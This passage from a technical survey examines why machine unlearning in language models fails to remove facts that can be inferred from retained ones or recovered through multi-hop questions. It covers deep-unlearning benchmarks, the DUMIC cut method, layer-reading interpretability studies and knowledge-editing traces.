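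A method could meet this condition by removing every fact from the model, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal deep unlearning set. Removing such a set blocks the deduction of k, but removing only part of it doesn't. The example has two such sets, {k, a} and {k, b}. Every minimal set includes k, because the closure contains k as long as k remains in the model.

Recall measures how much of a minimal set the method removed. Since there can be several minimal sets, it uses the set M that gives the method the best result:

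recall = maximum over M of |U ∩ M| ÷ |M|,

where the vertical bars count the facts in a set. Accuracy is the share of all the other facts that the model kept:

accuracy = |(K \ M) \ U| ÷ |K \ M|.

These are the scores for the example:

| Facts removed | Recall | Accuracy | Can someone still deduce k? |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | 1/2 | 1 | Yes |
| k and a | 1 | 1 | No |
| k and b | 1 | 1 | No |
| k, a and b | 1 | 0 | No |

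Accuracy is zero in the last row because the model should have kept either a or b and lost both.

The sets grow quickly as a family gains more facts and rules. Suppose the model also knows c, that Xavier's wife is Camila, and a follows from c under the rules. Removing k and a is no longer enough, because the model can derive a from c and then k from a. The minimal sets are now {k, a, c} and {k, b}, and removing k and a gives a recall of 2/3.

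In this case k can still be deduced at a recall of 2/3, or at any recall below 1. Any set of removed facts that blocks the deduction must contain a complete minimal set, so its recall is 1. A recall of 0.9 means the method came close, but someone who knows the rules can still deduce the target.

Finding the minimal set that best matches what a method removed can take an impractical amount of computing, so Wu and colleagues sample some of the minimal sets instead. For each combination of facts that implies the target, their program removes one fact at random, then does the same for the combinations that imply that fact. Finally, it puts back any fact that didn't need to be removed. For more than half of the facts in their test, repeated runs found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets. A sample can miss the best match, so the recall they report may be slightly too low.

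### One fact in a family of a hundred

Wu and colleagues first looked for suitable facts in real databases, but these had too many gaps. Some listed one country as the neighbour of another but not the reverse. The researchers also had trouble finding wording that reliably tested whether a model knew a fact. They therefore invented a family network, EDU-RELAT, with 100 people in four generations. It has 400 facts about family relationships, 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules that connect the relationships.

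They trained four models on all of these facts, then chose 55 family facts and made each model forget one at a time. They used gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO), task vectors and Who's Harry Potter (WHP). In this version, WHP lowers the probability of words that become more likely after extra training on the target. Every method has a setting for how strongly it unlearns. The table shows accuracy when that setting was strong enough for a recall of at least 0.8:

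| | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vectors | WHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Even the best combination, gradient ascent on Llama 2, lost 23 percent of the facts it should have kept. That is about 160 facts, whereas deep unlearning of a single target may require removing only about ten. WHP scores very low because its recall stayed well below 0.8 even at extreme settings.

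When Wu and colleagues instead required an accuracy of at least 0.8, gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.75 on Llama 2 and 0.73 on Llama 3, while NPO reached 0.70 and 0.44. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much damage, so the difficulty was in also removing the supporting facts.

These methods were unlikely to succeed because they trained only on the target fact, so they had no information about which other facts implied it. Any loss of supporting facts was a side effect. In other experiments, training on a retain set greatly reduces such side effects, but Wu and colleagues left it out. The results show that ordinary unlearning doesn't remove the right supporting facts by chance, but not how well the same methods would work if the developer put those facts in the forget set.

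Unlearning evidently spread more to facts closely related to the target than to other facts about the family, though. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8, the two Llama models kept more than 80 percent of the biographical facts but only about 60 percent of the family facts. If they had lost the target and a random 40 percent of the other family facts, they would have lost about 4.6 facts from a minimal set of ten, for a recall of 0.46. The best match among several sets would score somewhat higher, but probably not 0.8.

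The larger models did better, by around 0.1 in accuracy for the three more effective methods. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because larger models capture better how facts are connected. That is possible, but the comparison involves only four models, and the two small ones also differ from the Llama models in design and training data.

The wording of the questions could sometimes let a model guess a removed fact, which would make recall look lower and accuracy look higher than they were. To test whether a model retained the fact that Reid Perry's father is Richard Perry, the experimenters asked, "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?" There are only eleven possible relationships, and a first name usually rules out several.

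### Facts that only make another fact likely

Outside family trees, few useful inferences follow from strict rules. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu et al., 2025) gives the example of a model from which unlearning has removed the name of a company's chief executive. The model may retain the facts that a certain person oversees the company's operations, attends its board meetings and signs executive decisions. No strict rule implies that this person is the chief executive, but most people would conclude it.

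Wei and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed rules with a language model that judges how strongly a group of facts supports the target. For each removed fact, they examined the unlearned model as follows:

1. They started from the subject of the fact and looked up the people, places and things within three links of it in YAGO3-10, a public database of over a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia.
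2. They asked the unlearned model whether a given relation held between the subject and each of these, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the possible answers.
3. They kept the relation as a fact if the model answered "Yes" with enough confidence.
4. They repeated the process from each new person, place or thing, to build paths of up to three links, and kept only the paths that led to the object of the removed fact.
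5. They gave the resulting facts to OpenAI's o4-mini, which rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they supported the target. The prompt told it to use nothing else.

Confidence here means low entropy. With p for the probability of each of the three answers, the entropy is

H = −Σ p · log₂ p,

and Wei and colleagues accepted anything up to 1. This is a generous limit, because a model that is evenly split between "Yes" and "No" has an entropy of exactly 1. Before applying it, they rescaled each model's probabilities so that, for example, answers given with 80 percent confidence would be right about 80 percent of the time.

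Their score for unlearning is the average over 200 targets of

(rating before − rating after) ÷ rating before.

A score of 1 means no support remains, and 0 means unlearning changed nothing. The researchers calculated the score once with only the target and the model's confidence in it, as in a direct test, and once with all the connected facts.

They tried five unlearning methods on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, adjusting either all the weights or a small set of added ones, and presenting the targets as either sentences or questions. In all forty combinations, the score that included the connected facts was lower than the direct score. The drop was at least 20 percent in most combinations and over 30 percent in more than half.

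Some of these percentages come from methods that hardly worked. Training all of Llama's weights on random words in place of the true answers gave a direct score of 0.027, which fell to 0.007 with the connected facts. That is a drop of 74 percent, but both scores are too low to suggest that the model had forgotten the targets. The average score over the forty combinations falls from 0.34 to 0.24. Among the twelve with a direct score of at least 0.5, it falls from 0.80 to 0.68.

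The table shows some individual results. Two of the methods, NegGrad+ and SCRUB, also train on facts to be kept. NegGrad+ combines this with gradient ascent, while SCRUB pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. The last column gives the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer didn't change.

| | Direct score | Score with connected facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
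|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NPO, questions, added weights | 0.690 | 0.585 | 0.936 |
| Qwen, NegGrad+, sentences, all weights | 0.702 | 0.534 | 0.848 |
| Llama, SCRUB, sentences, added weights | 0.211 | 0.033 | 0.997 |
| Llama, SCRUB, questions, all weights | 0.959 | 0.658 | 0.145 |

Of the twelve stronger combinations, only the two in the top rows left at least 80 percent of nearby answers unchanged. In the other ten, the unlearning also disrupted many nearby facts, presumably including some that supported the target.

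The score is expected to fall when the judge has more facts to work with, but it is unclear how much of the fall comes from inference. The judge's instructions count a fact as direct support if its relation is "identical or logically similar" to the target's. Wei and colleagues describe a model that no longer confirmed that Alexander Morten played for Wanderers F.C. but still confirmed that he worked there. For a footballer, the two statements mean nearly the same thing, so residual knowledge in a different wording explains this better than a deduction from other facts.

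Another of their cases does involve an inference. Unlearning removed the fact that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey, but the model still confirmed that the township borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in Somerset County. Neighbouring towns are often in the same county, so the two retained facts are decent evidence for the removed one, though many towns lie on a county line.

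Some of the facts that the models confirmed were also wrong. A human rater followed a chain of facts to show that Mooresville is in Iredell County, North Carolina, but the chain placed Mecklenburg County inside Pineville, which is a town in that county. The rater gave the chain a 4 out of 5, while o4-mini gave the same collection of facts a 1.

Wei and colleagues compared o4-mini's ratings with those of three doctoral students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation. Some disagreements were due to human error, including one case where the raters gave zero to a collection of 47 facts that included the target itself. The comparison supports using o4-mini in place of human raters, but it doesn't show how often either would rate a false claim as supported. Testing this would require the judge to rate false targets too, such as the claim that Bridgewater is in the next county. If these also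 received high ratings, part of the measured leak would come from loose standards of inference.

When Wei and colleagues set a stricter confidence limit, which would exclude many doubtful facts, less support remained for the unlearned facts and the unlearning scores rose. They conclude that a model can infer an unlearned fact even from facts it holds with low confidence. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but it would be the same if the low-confidence answers were mostly errors that happened to link the right names.

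### Protecting the neighbours

Dahal and colleagues also describe their benchmark, GONE, as a test of deep unlearning, but they use the term differently. Their multi-hop questions start from the removed fact. For example, if a model has forgotten who directed a film, they ask about the director's country. Wu and colleagues would instead ask whether the model still knows other facts that imply who directed the film.

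GONE, which also includes commonsense facts from the ConceptNet database, was not designed to answer that second question. Its retained facts have no short path to the removed answer, so they exclude the facts that deep unlearning is about.

The NEDS method may even strengthen those facts. For a target t with neighbouring facts n, it minimizes

−log σ(−β · log(p_new(t) / p_original(t))) − λ · Σ wₙ · log p_new(n),

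where σ and β are as in NPO, wₙ is the weight of each neighbour, and λ sets how much the neighbours count overall. The second part is the training on related facts, which are close to the target in the database or similar in meaning. In Camila's family, the facts about her husband and Wyatt's father would be natural choices. NEDS would then train the model to keep both a and b while it forgot k, for a recall of 1/2.

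Dahal and colleagues found weak evidence for the same conclusion when they replaced 80 percent of the neighbours with random, unrelated entities. The forgetting score on multi-hop questions rose from 0.223 to 0.355, while the score on direct questions hardly changed. They suggest that protecting fewer true neighbours let the forgetting spread further along the chains. The evidence is weak because these runs produced little forgetting of any kind.

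Dahal and colleagues also introduce a knowledge connectivity score, which measures how much a model's answers overlap on average with the correct answers to reworded, reversed and multi-hop questions about the target. It fell by 0.52 after NEDS and by 0.18 after NPO. The score tests more ways of reaching the target than a single direct question does, but a model could fail all of those questions and still state every fact needed to deduce the target.

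### Choosing which support to remove

Removing every fact that supports a deduction does more damage than is needed to block it. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to remove only enough facts to block the deduction. (They are a different group from the one that built UGBench.) Their method, Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts (DUMIC), lists the facts to remove, and the developer can then remove them with gradient ascent, NPO or another existing method.

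A model that has unlearned the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter books, are siblings may still retain the fact that Arthur is the father of both. DUMIC searches for such connections between Ron and Ginny in three stages.

The program searches for a chain of relations from Ron to Ginny. It first asks the original model for facts about Ron and collects the names in the reply. A reply mentions only some of what the model associates with Ron, so the program also reads the activations in a middle layer and uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to translate them into likely words. It adds at most three new names for each part of the reply it inspects. It then asks the model how each name is related to Ron, drops any name for which the model gives no relation, and repeats the process from the remaining names. At the last permitted step, it only checks whether each name it has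 reached connects to Ginny.

**Pruning.** A path may connect Ron and Ginny only through the school they both attended, which isn't evidence that they are siblings. A language model therefore checks whether the facts on each path together support the target. The program then tests the original model on each remaining fact with a multiple-choice question, and keeps the fact only if the model answers correctly and with enough confidence.

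The remaining paths form a network from Ron to Ginny. A cut is a set of facts whose removal breaks every path through this network. DUMIC weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and picks the cut with the lowest total weight. The forget set is this cut plus the target fact.

Camila's family shows how the costs work. Suppose the target is again that Wyatt is her child, and the search has found these facts, with invented confidences:

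- Camila's husband is Xavier (0.7).
- Xavier's child is Wyatt (0.8).
- Camila's child is Nora (0.9).
- Nora's father is Xavier (0.5).
- Nora's brother is Wyatt (0.7).

Three paths lead from Camila to Wyatt. One goes through Xavier, one through Nora, and one through Nora and then Xavier. Taking the least certain fact on each path would remove Camila's marriage, Nora's father and Nora's brother, at a cost of 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.9. There are cheaper ways to break all three:

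| Facts removed | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Xavier's child is Wyatt; Nora's brother is Wyatt | 1.5 |
| Camila's husband is Xavier; Camila's child is Nora | 1.6 |
| Xavier's child is Wyatt; Camila's child is Nora | 1.7 |

DUMIC would choose the top row, so the model would forget three facts, including the target, instead of six. Wyatt would lose all his family connections, while the other family members would keep their connections to each other. DUMIC would remove Wyatt's family ties rather than Camila's because of a 0.1 difference in cost. Confidence is easy to measure, but it is a crude guide to how much a fact matters to people.

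### How well the cuts worked

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on two recent open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base. They extracted 4,122 facts from the seven Harry Potter books as a reference set. From the facts each model could recall, they chose the 100 with the most supporting paths as targets.

The search found more valid supporting paths when it used the names decoded from the middle layer. On Gemma, the number of paths rose from 828 to 1,376, and the share of targets with at least one path rose from 76 to 93 percent. On Qwen, the number rose from 2,218 to 2,618 and the share from 91 to 96 percent. A search of the reference facts found still more paths, with 2,794 on Gemma and 3,197 on Qwen. A cut can only break paths that the search has found, so some paths to the targets were bound to remain.

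The main score is based on the reference paths. A path counts as fully broken if the unlearned model gets any of its facts wrong or answers "Unknown". Otherwise, the path's score is the relative fall in the model's confidence in its weakest fact. If that confidence drops from 0.7 to 0.4, for example, the path scores 0.43. The table gives averages over five unlearning methods that adjusted all the weights:

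| Forget set | Qwen: support broken | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: support broken | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Targets and cut | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Targets and all support found | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Before unlearning, Gemma scored 0.81 on the reasoning tasks. On Qwen, reasoning hardly changed with any of the forget sets.

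Removing all the support did the most damage to nearby facts on both models. When all the support was removed on Gemma, gradient ascent and NPO broke every path, but both also scored zero for nearby answers and reasoning. The cuts avoided this and added only 132 facts to Gemma's 100 targets, compared with 539 when all the support was removed.

Part of DUMIC's advantage over removing the targets alone comes from its larger forget set, which gives the model more to train on. Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen by enlarging the targets-only set to the same 236 examples. The average score for broken support rose from 0.76 to 0.84, more than half of the way to DUMIC's 0.92. The remaining gain of about 0.07 comes from DUMIC's choice of facts, but the score for nearby answers fell by about as much, from 0.87 with the enlarged targets-only set to 0.79 with DUMIC.

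The score of 0.76 for removing the targets alone also needs explaining, since this forget set included no facts chosen because they support the targets. General damage to the model isn't enough to explain it, because losing about 11 percent of facts at random would break a path of two facts only about 21 percent of the time. Unlearning may have spread to closely related facts, as it seems to have done in the family test. Some of the 100 targets may also support others, since they come from the same books and are among the best-connected facts in them.

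When the experimenters trained only a small set of weights added to Qwen, removing just the targets gave negative scores with three of the five methods (−0.64 at worst), because the model became more confident in the supporting facts. DUMIC raised the score for all five methods, but only gradient ascent reached a high value (0.79).

DUMIC also worked less well with more targets. When training updated all of Qwen's weights, the average score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have found fewer of the supporting paths for the additional targets.

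The score covers only the facts that support the target, so a model could score high without having forgotten the target itself. A developer would have to test separately whether the model still states the target when asked.

### Who makes the inference

The main objection to all this evidence is that the unlearned model never has to make the inference. In the family test, a program applies the rules. Wei and colleagues use o4-mini for the reasoning, and Wang and colleagues count broken paths. The results show that someone could work out the removed fact from the model's answers, but they aren't evidence of indirect use because they don't show that the model does so itself.

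A model may not deduce a removed fact from the retained facts that imply it. The models that Balesni and colleagues tested couldn't combine two separately learned invented facts without written reasoning, and the facts in EDU-RELAT are also invented. A model that still knows who Camila's husband and Wyatt's father are might therefore be unable to name Camila's child without working it out in writing.

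Wu and colleagues still count such a case as a failure, because an adversary who extracts the two supporting facts can deduce the removed fact. Wei and colleagues count a fact as unlearned only if even a strong adversary can't infer it from the model's answers to well-chosen questions. They say that making the model deny the fact is often not enough, and that people will stop trusting unlearning if they can reconstruct a supposedly erased fact.

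This is a good argument about privacy, because someone who wants to keep a family relationship secret has no reason to care whether the model or the user makes the final deduction. It is weaker as an argument about what the model knows, because two models could give identical answers about the supporting facts even if only one could use the target fact in its own reasoning.

The argument also depends on what the adversary already knows. Wei and colleagues' procedure looks for paths that end at the object of the removed fact, so the tester has to know the answer in advance, like someone who suspects something and wants to confirm it. Discovering an unknown fact can be much harder, though in some cases it is easy. For example, to find Camila's child, a user only has to ask who her husband is and then who his children are.

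In another of Wei and colleagues' examples, the inference would be much less obvious. The removed fact is that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The supporting facts are that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. A user who didn't already have the building in mind would have little reason to pick it out from the company's other properties or to conclude that the architects had designed it.

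Deep unlearning also conflicts with the usual standard for unlearning, which is to match a model retrained without the removed fact. A model retrained without k would still learn a and b from the rest of its training data. It would have a recall of 1/2 and fail the deep unlearning test, even though retraining removes k as completely as possible. People disagree about whether developers should also remove implied facts, but no method can satisfy both standards in such a case.

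EDU-RELAT could also help test whether a model makes these deductions itself. An experimenter would remove k from one copy of the model, k and a from another, and k and an unrelated family fact from a third, then ask each copy who Camila's child is. If, over many families, the copy without a answered correctly much less often than the other two, those two were probably reconstructing k. If all three did equally well, their correct answers came from something else, such as guessing or traces of k left in the weights.

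## How a network looks up a fact in direct and multi-hop questions

Researchers can examine the calculations a model makes between receiving a question and giving an answer. If they can read Stephen King's name inside the network before the model writes it, the name's location may help explain why unlearning stops the model from answering one question but not another.

### Reading a layer

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers, its state. The states pass through a series of layers (32 in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3). In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each state, so the state of a question's last token can include information from a book title near the beginning. A small network called the MLP then processes each state separately and adds its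 result to that state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a score for every possible next token.

The simplest way to read an earlier state is to apply this last conversion to it directly, a method called the logit lens. It gives only single tokens and works poorly on early layers. *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, which introduced DUMIC, used a related tool to find supporting facts.

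*Patchscopes* (2024) describes a more general method:

1. The experimenter runs the model on a question and records the state of one token at one layer.
2. The experimenter runs the model on a second prompt, which ends with a placeholder such as "x".
3. At a chosen layer, the recorded state replaces the placeholder's state.
4. The model continues the text.

If the second prompt is a list of names with a short description of each, the model should name and describe whatever the recorded state represents.

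However, the model also does some computation during the second run. If the recorded state represents only a song title and the experimenter inserts it at an early layer, the remaining layers may look up the singer. A readable name is therefore evidence that the state contains enough information to produce the name, but not that the model had already worked it out or used it to answer the question.

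### A later look-up for the second hop

Shah and colleagues used this method to find out why two-hop questions recovered more answers than direct ones after unlearning. They compared the prompt "The author of The Shining is" with one that identified the book by its protagonist, Jack Torrance. They recorded the states at every layer of the original Llama 3.1 and inserted them into a prompt that repeats words, starting with "cat is cat".

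For the direct question, King's name appeared in the middle layers. For the two-hop question, *The Shining* appeared in layers 1 to 11 and King in layers 12 to 32. After unlearning, the researchers could rarely recover King's name from the direct question, but the two-hop question still produced the book and then the author.

They suggest that unlearning mainly disrupts the middle layers, where the model finds the answer to a direct question. The model needs more layers to work out that a two-hop question is about King, so it looks him up in later layers that unlearning may not have disrupted.

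The paper's abstract presents this as the reason unlearning fails on multi-hop questions, but the main text calls it a "candidate explanation", which is more accurate. The evidence is a single example, which Shah and colleagues chose because unlearning had worked on the direct question and failed on the two-hop one. They describe the results after unlearning without giving figures, and say a quantitative analysis is beyond the paper's scope. They also didn't change anything inside the network to test whether the later look-up produced the answer.

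The layer numbers don't show that there are two separate routes, because the middle of a 32-layer network overlaps with layers 12 to 32. The explanation also leaves unclear whether the model can still use a removed fact that comes first in a chain, such as the name of Tesla's chief executive in a question about his birthplace. The model would presumably look that fact up in layers 1 to 11, earlier than for a direct question, and whether the fact survived would depend on how far into the earlier layers the disruption reached.

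An experimenter could test this explanation by copying the original weights back into the middle layers of the unlearned model, which should restore the direct answer. Copying back only the later layers should make little difference, because unlearning hardly damaged them. The explanation also fits the higher accuracy on three-hop questions, if each extra hop further delays the final look-up.

### Finding the bridge too late

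Shah and colleagues took their approach from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which studied six models that had not undergone unlearning. That paper used 82,020 two-hop prompts built from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

For each model, they compared two groups of a few hundred questions. In one group, the model answered both the two-hop question and its first hop correctly. In the other, it answered each hop correctly on its own but failed the two-hop question. These are the results for Llama 3 with eight billion parameters:

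| | Bridge readable at end of first hop | Average layer where it first appears | Answer readable at last token | Average layer where it first appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop question correct | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| Two-hop question wrong | 46% | 11.9 | 40% | 17.2 |

The order matches what Shah and colleagues saw in a closely related model, this time with several hundred questions. The test was lenient, because a name counted as readable if it appeared in any of three continuations at any insertion layer, which gave 96 attempts for each recorded state. The bridge was still unreadable in more than half of the cases, either because the method missed it or because the model reached the answer another way.

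When Llama 3 failed, both names appeared three or four layers later than when it succeeded. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes identifies Lennon so late that the remaining layers don't contain the fact about his wife. In two of the six models, though, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes.

Biran and colleagues tested the idea with a procedure they call back-patching, which gives the model more layers to work with. They recorded a state at a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer in the same position, and let the model continue. Depending on the model and the token, 32 to 66 percent of the failed questions had at least one choice of layers that produced the correct answer. A 32-layer network has 496 such choices, so some of these successes may be luck. They don't offer back-patching as a practical way to answer questions, because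 they could identify the layers that worked only after seeing the results.

If a model fails a two-hop question after unlearning, that is weak evidence that the removed fact is gone, even if the model could answer the question before. Unlearning might have slightly weakened the look-up of a retained fact, so that the bridge entity (the answer to the first hop) appears a few layers later, too late for the model to complete the second hop.

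Back-patching could help detect such cases. An experimenter would apply it to the two-hop questions that the unlearned model fails, and do the same with a reference model that never learned the fact. If it recovered clearly more answers from the unlearned model than from the reference model, the unlearned model probably still contains the fact. The reference model is necessary because back-patching makes almost 500 attempts per question, so even a model without the fact will sometimes produce the right name.

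### Facts that a model can state but not use

The experiments in *Hopping Too Late* used models whose training data was largely unknown. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled the data completely by training a small eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. They also trained it on 273,600 two-hop questions built from only 38,000 of those facts. The other 2,000 facts appeared in training only on their own.

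In the table, "practised" means the first kind of fact and "isolated" means the second. The model learned to state both kinds, and the test used combinations it had not seen. The last column gives the accuracy of a modified "looped" model.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect | 1.00 |
| Isolated | Practised | Improves late in training | 0.97 |
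| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 0.97 |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 0.84 |

The ordinary model could use an isolated fact to find the bridge entity, but even with longer training it couldn't use one to get from the bridge entity to the answer.

The reason seems to be that the upper layers learned to look up the second fact of a two-hop question only for practised facts. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer by about layer 5, and the upper layers only need to convert it into an output. Zhang, Wang and colleagues checked this by predicting the final state from the layer 5 state with a simple linear formula. The formula worked almost perfectly for single facts and much less well for two-hop questions, where the lower layers find only the bridge and the upper layers still have to look up the second fact.

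In a further experiment, the researchers trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, supplied as internal states instead of words. Accuracy on the failing combinations rose substantially, even though this extra training included no two-hop questions. Evidently, the ordinary model had lacked a version of the isolated facts that its upper layers could use. The looped model instead solves the problem by passing the states through the same four layers twice, so whatever those layers learn from a direct statement is also available for the second hop.

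This gives Shah and colleagues' explanation a plausible mechanism. A large model may effectively store who wrote *The Shining* twice, in the layers that answer direct questions and in later layers that handle second hops. Unlearning through direct questions could damage the first copy and leave the second intact.

But if large models work like this small one, the second copy should exist only for facts that the model has been trained to combine with others. Results on TOFU's invented authors don't fit this account well. The models learned about these authors from separate question-and-answer pairs, yet Shah and colleagues found almost the same leak for them as for celebrities. Perhaps some of TOFU's answers provided the necessary training, or perhaps the models used shortcuts to answer.

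A two-hop test can also make a model seem to have thoroughly forgotten the isolated facts when it hasn't. Suppose a developer trained the small model to refuse direct questions about them. It would fail those questions and the two-hop questions that end with an isolated fact, even though all 2,000 facts could still be in its weights.

### Facts that remain in the middle layers

Wang and colleagues, who built UGBench, report that unlearned models tend to retain the target facts in their middle layers while answering. They give this as one of two reasons why unlearning performs poorly on reworded and related questions. The other is that the models can still recall paraphrases of the answers.

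The result is hard to reconcile with Shah and colleagues' account, in which unlearning succeeds in the middle layers. The two groups used different models and data, and unlearning methods may also act in different layers. But if a fact is still readable in the middle layers when a model fails a direct question, whatever blocks the answer must act in later layers.

*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) found a clear case of such a late block in models fine-tuned to forget information only when the prompt asks them to. The models' internal states favoured the answer until the final layer, which switched to "forgot". These models must still answer other prompts, so the result is not surprising, and gradient ascent may work quite differently. Still, the result suggests another explanation for leaks through multi-hop questions. A direct question may trigger a late block that a differently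 worded two-hop question doesn't.

Wang and colleagues propose PERMU, a method meant to stop the model from retrieving the fact. It adds random noise to the tokens that name the subject, such as "Prince Charles" in a question about his son. The noise makes the fact hard to recall, so the model's most likely next words are ones that merely fit the grammar or context. PERMU then subtracts the original word probabilities from the probabilities produced with noise, which lowers the correct answer's score, and trains the model to match the result.

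It is unclear whether PERMU would stop a model from answering the Jack Torrance question. Its training disturbs the subject's name, but the two-hop question never mentions *The Shining*, so the model has to produce the book's representation itself. The reasoning questions in UGBench don't test this case if they follow Wang and colleagues' example, which asks for the birthday of Prince Charles's son. That question names Charles, who is the subject of the removed fact, and the removed fact is the first hop.

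### Old answers that return after an edit

In Shah and colleagues' example, the removed fact supplies the final answer. Research on knowledge editing gives some evidence about removed facts that serve as premises.

*KELE* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned that Barack Obama is the US president. After an edit, the model correctly names Joe Biden when asked directly, but it may still answer "Michelle" instead of "Jill" when asked for the president's wife. The researchers suspected that a trace of the old fact caused this error.

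To measure the trace, they gave the edited model a prompt for the changed fact and looked at the score D that it assigned to the old answer o. Their Retain Score is

(D_o − μ) ÷ σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all tokens. A high value means that "Obama" still stands out from most of the vocabulary, even if "Biden" now scores higher.

Researchers edited GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, with ROME and tested it on multi-hop questions from MQuAKE. When more of the old facts remained in the model, it gave the original answer more often and the new correct answer less often. How strongly an old fact remains therefore helps predict when it will affect a multi-hop answer, even though the direct answer has changed.

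This correlation has other possible causes. The researchers added up the Retain Scores of all the edited facts behind each question, so questions with several edits would tend to have higher totals. Facts that leave a strong trace are also likely to be famous. Many texts mention Michelle Obama together with the presidency, and a model could name her through that association without using the old fact about who is president.

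Their own editing method, KELE, provides a better test because it deliberately weakens the trace. While inserting the new fact, it also minimizes

max(0, D_o − D_k),

where D_k is the k-th highest score. This penalizes the old answer only while it ranks among the model's top k choices.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing* (2024), GPT-J's Retain Scores fell further after KELE than after ROME. The researchers report that KELE also did better than other editing methods on multi-hop questions, which supports the idea that the old facts had been interfering. These results don't show how often the original answers came from a trace of the old fact and how often they came from direct associations.

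These results don't apply directly to unlearning, because an edit gives the model a new answer that competes with the old one. Unlearning may leave no competing answer, so even a weak trace of the old fact could be enough to determine the model's answer.

### Association as a rival explanation

A model that connects Jack Torrance directly with Stephen King doesn't need to look up the author of *The Shining* at any layer. Ju and colleagues, cited by Zhang, Fang and colleagues, found that such shortcuts contribute to edited models' failures on multi-hop questions.

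Biran and colleagues tried to exclude these cases with two shortened prompts. For the *Imagine* question, these were "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they discarded the question for that model. This removed between 10 and 14 percent of the full set. The share was probably higher among questions the models could answer, because the full set includes many they couldn't answer in any form.

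The Jack Torrance question would probably fail this filter, because a model given "The author of Jack Torrance is" will very likely write "Stephen King". Shah and colleagues' only worked example is therefore a poor test of whether a model chains look-ups or uses a direct association. They did find *The Shining* in the early layers, as a chain would require. But Torrance's name is closely associated with the book's title, so the title could appear there without contributing to the answer.

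If association is the main cause, leaks should be most common where many training texts mention the description and the removed name together. Removing one connection between them would do little to prevent leaks, because the model would have learned many others. Where in the network the look-up happens would matter less.

An experimenter could test this more directly by changing the bridge inside the network. While the model processes the Jack Torrance question, the experimenter would replace the internal state that represents *The Shining* with one that represents *Dracula*. If the model uses the bridge, its answer should change to Bram Stoker. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did a similar swap in their small model, but with another state for the same entity. Late in training, the answer usually stayed correct after the swap, while adding random noise to the bridge's state reduced accuracy.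 These results are good evidence that the small model used the bridge.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model that fails the direct question about *The Shining* after unlearning but still answers the two-hop one.

| Experiment on the unlearned model | The fact survives in later layers | A late block misses the two-hop question | Torrance leads straight to King |
|---|---|---|---|
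| Read the middle layers during the direct question | King absent | King present | No clear prediction |
| Restore the original later layers and ask the direct question | Still fails | Answers "Stephen King" | No clear prediction |
| Replace *The Shining* with *Dracula* inside the two-hop question | "Bram Stoker" | "Bram Stoker" | "Stephen King" |

Shah and colleagues' observations after unlearning fit the first prediction in the top row, while those of Wang and colleagues fit the second. The answer may depend on the unlearning method, so experimenters would need to test each one separately. They should also use many chains and check that the model can name the replacement book's author when the book appears in an ordinary two-hop question.

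## Written reasoning and problem solving

A model that answers a two-hop question without writing out its reasoning has to fit both look-ups into one pass through its layers. If it writes out its reasoning, it can write down the bridge entity and then start the second look-up from the first layer. That should make an unlearned fact easier to use, provided the model can still produce it.

Writing out the reasoning can also make a multi-hop question harder to answer. To work out step by step where Tesla's chief executive was born, a model first has to name the chief executive, and unlearning trained it to fail that question. If it writes "Elon Musk", the user can read the removed fact in the reasoning, even when the final answer is "I don't know".

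Suppose a model writes the removed fact correctly with probability s. Let r be its chance of a correct final answer when it has written the fact, and u its chance when it hasn't. Its accuracy is then

s × r + (1 − s) × u.

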